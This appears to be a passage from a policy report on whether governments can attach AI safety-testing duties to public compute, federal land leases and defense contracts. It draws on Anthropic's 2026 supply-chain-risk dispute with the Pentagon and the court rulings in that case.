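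The data may attract developers more than the money. The agreement offers to combine companies' expertise with the department's "unique data assets", which include scientific data from the national laboratories. Developers can buy more chips, but they may not be able to get these data elsewhere. The sample documents already include a data use agreement, to which a duty to test any model trained on the data could be added. How much a frontier developer would give up for this access is unknown.

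### How public and private computing compare

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of November 2. The table compares this amount with the sums above.

| Sum | What it is for | How many times larger are Anthropic's commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million | Five years of running the NAIRR operations center | About 25,600 |
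| $293 million | Genesis Mission research awards | About 3,050 |
| More than $800 million | Partners' support for the Genesis Mission | About 1,100 |
| $5 billion | Nvidia's reported investment in Safe Superintelligence | About 180 |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic will spend the money over many years, and not all of it on computing. The public sums also leave out the cost of the national laboratories' supercomputers, which are the government's most valuable contribution.

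Electricity use is a fairer way to compare those machines. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers lists Frontier at Oak Ridge at about 25 megawatts and Aurora at Argonne at about 39. The gigawatt that Nvidia promised Thinking Machines is about 16 times their combined total. Newer machines at the laboratories will narrow the gap, but a company would not get a whole machine, because the INCITE program divides its share of the time among many projects.

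### Who needs public compute?

A university group that wants to train a model of moderate size may have no alternative to a public program, and neither may a nonprofit or a young company without rich investors. These users would probably accept a testing duty as long as it did not cost more than the computing time was worth. The duty could be useful even though none of them is known to be at the frontier, because a specialized biology model can be dangerous without being good at anything else.

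A condition might also bind a company before it becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a startup accepts public computing time in its first year on the condition that it test all its later models. If it reaches the frontier five years later, the condition could still apply, as long as the agreement says so.

But the recent entrants never went through such a stage of dependence. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first round, 400 times the largest Genesis award. Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a product, and it went to Nvidia for computing power once it had what Sutskever described to Bloomberg as "research that is worthy of scaling up". A university group with a comparable breakthrough would probably also find investors before it needed frontier-scale computing, and it could then choose private money that doesn't carry the safety duty.

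### Federal land and power

Large developers may need land, power and permits more than money. Data centers can go up faster on Energy Department sites because the department speeds up permits, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. Many of these sites already have power lines from their years of nuclear work. Builders can also avoid zoning disputes and much of the local opposition that has held up projects elsewhere.

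The best evidence that this matters to a frontier developer is OpenAI's August 2026 agreement to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio, on a mix of private and Energy Department land (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI says it needs the capacity partly for "frontier training", and that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

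The government also helped arrange the electricity supply. Its trade agreement with Japan provides $33.3 billion for new gas-fired power at the site, according to the Department of Energy (2026). But private companies still provide much of the support. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

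A condition in the Ohio lease would not bind OpenAI directly, because the department is leasing the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI will then lease the data center from SB Energy, for 20 years according to OpenAI's announcement or ten according to Axios. To reach OpenAI, the department would have to require SB Energy to pass a safety duty on to its tenant, as in a flow-down clause.

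Under the published terms, SB Energy will pay for faster cleanup of the site and for the new power lines the project needs. It will also give $40 million to local communities and cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies. The department's fact sheet mentions no duty to test or protect the AI models that the data center will produce.

### The lease terms that never applied

The government once planned to put such duties in its leases. In January 2025 President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers. As far as their legal authority allowed, the departments were to require companies that leased the land to:

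- follow federal security standards for the site, including for the protection of model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to evaluate models for national security and other significant risks;
- take part in regular assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security;
- report who had invested in the data center and in the models that ran on it.

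The evaluations would have covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, including an unreleased one such as Northgate's Osprey. This is much closer to a company-wide condition than the GSA clause. The evaluations would still have missed models trained at other sites, so a developer with several data centers could have moved its most sensitive work elsewhere.

The order also would not have bound OpenAI directly in the Ohio project. It required companies that own or operate the data center and have a contract with one of the two departments to sign the evaluation agreement. In Ohio that would be SB Energy or its affiliate, which does not develop the models. OpenAI would be only a tenant, so SB Energy would have needed OpenAI to promise to make the evaluations possible.

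President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House objected to diversity and climate requirements in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), so the safety terms may not have been the main reason he revoked it. The Energy Department announced its sites a day later, and the revoked terms apparently never applied to any of them.

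The new order offers federal land to data center projects and directs agencies to look for loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives that could support them. A project can qualify if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order attaches no AI safety duties to this help, but it does not forbid agencies from adding them to a lease or loan.

### How far could land conditions reach?

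The other federal sites also have intermediaries. At Paducah, Kentucky, the department chose Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at a private cost of more than $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The announcement names no AI developer. At Savannah River, South Carolina, the government selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

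In Idaho, the Department of Energy told applicants it expected projects to be viable without direct federal funding, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*. Applicants could discuss providing computing power as part of the deal, so the department could ask for safety tests too.

An agency has more freedom to do this in a lease than in a permit. An agency that issues a clean-water permit, for example, generally has to tie its conditions to the clean-water law, which would make a duty to test an AI model hard to justify. A lease condition would still have to fall within the agency's statutory powers and the constitutional limits on funding conditions.

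So far OpenAI is the only developer on the comparison list with a confirmed place at one of these sites, and it already sells to the government. A land condition would therefore not reach any more developers. But it could cover more of OpenAI's work than a condition on ChatGPT, because it would apply while the company was training a model. A 20-year lease would also last much longer than the company's current federal contracts.

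The two startups are unlikely to need federal land soon. Thinking Machines expects its first Vera Rubin systems in early 2027, a year before the Ohio site's first capacity is due and about four years before construction at Paducah is expected to finish. Developers can also build entirely on private land. Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land, which would close this route if Congress passed it.

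The best time to add a safety duty is before anyone signs. In Ohio, the department would now probably need SB Energy's consent to change the terms, and SB Energy would need OpenAI's. The government had a better chance to add one at Savannah River in July 2026, because it had not yet negotiated the lease with Amentum.

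## Could a developer drop its contracts to avoid the conditions?

A large developer can afford to lose its direct federal contracts, which bring in a tiny share of its revenue. Leaving becomes expensive if the government retaliates, or if customers who sell to the government also drop the developer. The closest precedent is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic refused terms it considered unsafe, so its case shows how expensive leaving can be, but it doesn't show that a developer would leave to avoid safety duties.

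### What the contracts are worth

Each of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements allows payments of up to $200 million, or an average of at most $25 million a quarter over two years. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing of November 2, 2026. The Next Web reported the same month that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

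| Developer | Quarter | Revenue | $25 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter, 2026 | About $17 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Third quarter, 2025 | About $3.4 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | Third quarter, 2026 | $10 billion | 0.25% |

These percentages probably overstate what the Pentagon paid, because they are based on the contract ceiling and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company at signing. Spread over two years, that is about $250,000 a quarter, or about 0.0015 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

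But the ceiling also leaves out a lot of business. Other agencies buy the same models under separate agreements, and contractors build the models into products they sell to the government. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a court declaration that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue could be at risk from Pentagon-related work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is at least twice the $100 million a year the 2025 agreement allows.

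Unnamed insiders in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave a much higher figure, expecting a lasting blacklisting to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Nobody can check that estimate, but the 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth so little that most of the loss must come from other customers.

### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic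 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic gave its reasons for the two limits in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and said that using them this way could endanger American troops and civilians. It also considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see how the military used Claude or shut down a model it had delivered. It was therefore asking the Pentagon to promise to observe them.

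Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the conditions, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with any agency.

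Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War–era law. The president could have used it to force a change in Anthropic's contract terms, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*. A developer can't avoid the conditions by dropping its contract if the government can compel it to supply its products. Hegseth did not carry out this threat, and Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that it contradicted his other threat because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

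Amodei refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He repeated that offer in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and promised to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition. If the Pentagon had simply accepted, Anthropic would have lost a customer worth a fraction of 1 percent of its revenue.

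### How the government responded

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. The same day, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for trying out AI. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

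In his own announcement, Hegseth went further and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power and each owned at least 10 percent of the company, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A developer can drop its own federal contracts, but it can hardly do without cloud and chip companies, the largest of which are federal contractors.

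Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no such power and that a designation could affect only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was narrower than his announcement. Amodei read it as leaving the vast majority of customers unaffected.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10** grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 about attacks through the technology supply chain. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems.
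- **Section 4713 of Title 41** is part of the 2018 supply-chain law that the Department of Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear a challenge to a designation under it.

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on March 9. As of September 2026, it was the only American company that had ever received such a designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

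The government justified the designations by citing concerns about Anthropic's control over military use of Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called in real time, which would be impractical for a commander under fire.

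Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon formally ended the $200 million agreement. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But the government told the California court in the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. In practice, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models by September.

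### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a "backdoor". Lin also cited a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," about the contract they were still negotiating. Michael sent it the day after the designation, when he had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

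The ruling canceled the designation under section 3252 and barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. Judge Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, finding that no law authorized it. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Neither side disputed this. Anthropic accepts in its brief that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, criticized the August ruling for discounting the risk of a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. But he also accepts, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), that a company may "decline" the government's business.

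The appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under section 4713 on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic argued that the law's definition of a supply-chain risk implies hostile intent because it uses words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skillful control and "deny", another word in the law, as declining to allow something. It held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

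Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress wrote the law to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her and expects the ruling to make companies wary of defense work.

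Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Under Lin's reasoning, a company that refuses the government's terms loses little more than the contract, but under the appeals court's reasoning, it can also lose the right to supply other Pentagon contractors.

The September ruling may not cover a developer that leaves to avoid a safety duty. The majority was concerned with restrictions on a product that the military uses. If Northgate, the invented developer, refused to test its unreleased model Osprey and let its contract for Heron expire, it would not be restricting anything the military uses, so the Pentagon would need another ground for a designation. Northgate would be at greater risk of designation if it withdrew Heron mid-contract, because the majority's definition of "deny" could cover that.

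The law could change again soon. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government's appeal in the California case was also open as of October.

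Congress could settle the matter for future disputes. In July 2026 a defense bill included a ban on designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban, if enacted, would make refusal much safer, whether a developer objected to a dangerous use of its model or to a testing requirement.

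### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Rao estimated under oath that if all the government's measures took full effect, Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". According to The Standard, the estimate for total revenue accounted for how likely each customer was to read the restrictions broadly. Rao had reason to stress the damage because he was trying to persuade a court to block the measures. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence against his figures.

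If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, for example, the loss would be 30 times the most the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic in a year under the 2025 agreement. Almost all of the loss would come from other customers.

In the first weeks, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with defense.

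Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Growth had been faster before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and customers' complaints about Anthropic's models. The company also had $131 billion on hand, more than 600 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

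This growth does not prove Rao wrong, because customers faced the full set of measures only briefly. On March 26, a month after they began, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. The designation under the 2018 law is a better test because it remained in force. The appeals court refused to suspend it on April 8, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The evidence so far supports that assessment, since Anthropic grew quickly while the Pentagon was shutting it out. Whether Anthropic could have withstood a boycott by every military contractor is unknown.

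Anthropic still lists the dispute as a business risk in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. The company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warns that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). But Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects large losses.

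### Do contractors leave?

Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, argues that contractors fight over terms but rarely leave. A company that left would lose the income from the contract, influence over how the government uses and regulates its technology, some of its reputation, and perhaps customers who sell to the government themselves.

The opposite view is based on the revenue figures above. If federal work brings in a quarter of 1 percent of a company's revenue, even a moderately expensive condition could cost more than the work is worth. On this view, companies stay in the market only if the government punishes those that leave, and a government that does this is no longer acting just as a customer.

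Google's withdrawal from Project Maven supports parts of both. Wildeford explains in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the Pentagon started the project in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects in the footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

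Google lost little by leaving. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, while Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion that year. Some employees hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's revenue. The Pentagon did not designate Google a supply-chain risk, and other companies, including Palantir, took over the work.

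But Google never left the federal market as a whole, and it soon returned to large defense contracts. In December 2022 it won a place on a Pentagon cloud contract with a $9 billion ceiling. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed one of the $200 million agreements five months later. Tillipman could fairly count this as a dispute over terms that ended with Google taking defense contracts again.

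Google's employees objected to the purpose of the work, so Maven is weak evidence of how companies respond when they find compliance too burdensome. A closer case came a few months later, in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. The second reason concerns compliance, although critics suspected that Google also had little chance of winning.

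Outside the AI industry, some organizations have clearly given up federal money over compliance terms. Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, refused to sign a pledge to comply with Title IX, the federal ban on sex discrimination in education. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal grants to its students brought only its financial aid program under the law. Congress extended the law to whole institutions in 1988. The college eventually gave up federal student aid and replaced it with private money, but the great majority of American colleges accepted the broader coverage and kept the aid.

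In a more recent case, in October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, withdrew its application for a two-year, $1.5 million National Science Foundation grant for security work. The grant's terms restricted diversity programs throughout the organization, including in work the grant did not fund, and let the government demand the money back after a violation. The foundation's annual budget was about $5 million, so it gave up funding equal to roughly 15 percent of its budget in each of the two years. Proportionally, that is far more than any frontier developer would lose by giving up its 2025 defense agreement.

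In both cases the organization objected on principle to a condition that governed everything it did. Neither organization is much like a frontier developer, but the cases suggest that company-wide conditions are more likely than product conditions to drive suppliers away. They also suggest that the share of revenue at stake is a poor predictor of which suppliers will leave. No documented case was found of a frontier developer giving up federal work to avoid a safety duty.

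Anthropic's experience also weakens the argument about lost influence. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) includes a comment that the company risked losing its say in how the military adopts AI. Anthropic did lose much of that influence, but on April 17, seven weeks after the president's order, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the company's Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. The government evidently wanted Mythos enough to keep talking to a company it had blacklisted. A developer with an ordinary model would have less reason to expect the same treatment.

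Refusing conditions can also help a company's reputation. Fortune notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they feared commercial pressure, and that principles may motivate Anthropic's staff unusually strongly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They would probably be less sympathetic to a developer that gave up its contracts to avoid testing its models.

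### Which safety duties would be worth leaving over?

A developer deciding whether to leave would compare the cost of the condition with everything it would lose. Suppose Northgate had Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter, and its federal contract brought in the full $25 million each quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that margin, Northgate would earn a profit of $2.75 million a quarter from the contract, and a condition that cost more than that would make the contract unprofitable.

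Delay could cost much more than testing. If Northgate had to hold back every new model for 30 days while officials examined it, and the wait cost it 1 percent of one month's revenue, it would lose about $57 million, more than twice the quarter's income from the contract. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer might accept a demanding test and reject a short waiting period.

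Many safety duties in federal contracts would add little to what California already requires of the largest developers and what New York will require from January 2027. Northgate would still have to meet the state requirements if it gave up its federal contracts. It would gain by dropping them only if the federal condition went well beyond state law, for example by requiring government approval before a release.

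Competition gives a developer reasons both to stay and to leave. If only Northgate dropped its contracts, its rivals would take over its federal customers, as OpenAI and others did after Anthropic's dispute. But if the condition forced those rivals to delay their models, Northgate could release its own sooner and win commercial customers from them. The government would have the most trouble keeping developers in the federal market if the condition slowed them in competing for commercial customers, who provide nearly all their revenue.

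The government could also lawfully make leaving more expensive. Lin found no statute that allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors to deal with Anthropic, but Congress could write one. As it did with Huawei equipment, it could bar federal contractors from using certain models, even in their private work, in this case models whose developers had not met the safety terms. Northgate would then lose contractors' commercial business as well as its own federal sales, and might find that harder to give up than $25 million a quarter.

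### Leaving in part

A developer can avoid some conditions without leaving the federal market by changing who signs the contract, what it sells or how the product reaches the agency.

If a public-sector subsidiary signs the contract, as OpenAI's and Google's did in 2025, a company-wide condition that binds only the signer would not reach the parent company. A condition on the delivered model would still apply. The government could close this gap by extending the company-wide condition to affiliates, since its March 2026 designation of Anthropic already covered the products of the company's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as its own.

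**A separate government model.** Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. They have fewer guardrails than the commercial versions, according to Understanding AI. A company-wide condition would cover both Claude Gov and commercial Claude, but a product condition on Claude Gov would not cover commercial Claude, so Anthropic could meet it without changing what it sells to everyone else.

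Government and commercial versions of a model are not always separate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A condition on every model that agencies use would therefore have covered commercial Claude. A developer could also build both versions on the same underlying model, because training a second one from scratch would be very expensive. A drafter could then reach both versions by applying the testing duty to the underlying model, before any filters or special training are added.

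**Sales through resellers only.** If Northgate sold only to cloud companies and integrators, a safety duty would reach it only through a flow-down clause, and a clause that covers only suppliers handling government data could easily miss it. Anthropic, for example, only provided its model for Pentagon systems and could not see what military users typed, so such a clause would not cover it.

Resellers offer less protection against exclusion. The Pentagon barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, and an internal State Department instruction was to "strip them out as a sub". NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts also covers subcontractors. So a developer that sells only through other companies could avoid a safety duty at first but still lose the business if the government noticed and objected.

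A developer could give up defense work and keep its civilian customers, or the reverse. That would free it from a condition that one department wrote into its own contracts, but not from a government-wide clause or an act of Congress. Anthropic ended up in roughly this position after the two court rulings. The Pentagon could exclude it, but civilian agencies could no longer rely on the president's order to do so.

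| Arrangement | Condition on the delivered model | Company-wide condition on the signer only | Company-wide condition that includes affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector subsidiary | Still applies | Misses the parent company | Still applies |
| Separate government model | Applies to that model only | Still applies | Still applies |
| Resellers only | Binds the reseller; reaches the developer only through a flow-down | Misses the developer | Misses the developer unless the reseller must pass it on |
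| Leaving one department | Ends in that department | Ends if only that department requires it | Ends if only that department requires it |
| Leaving completely | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The table assumes that the condition ends with the contract. A drafter could make some duties last longer, such as a promise to test any model the developer began training during the contract. That would stop Northgate from signing for a year, collecting the money and leaving just before Osprey was finished. But Northgate would see the clause before signing, and a longer duty would give it more reason to turn the contract down.
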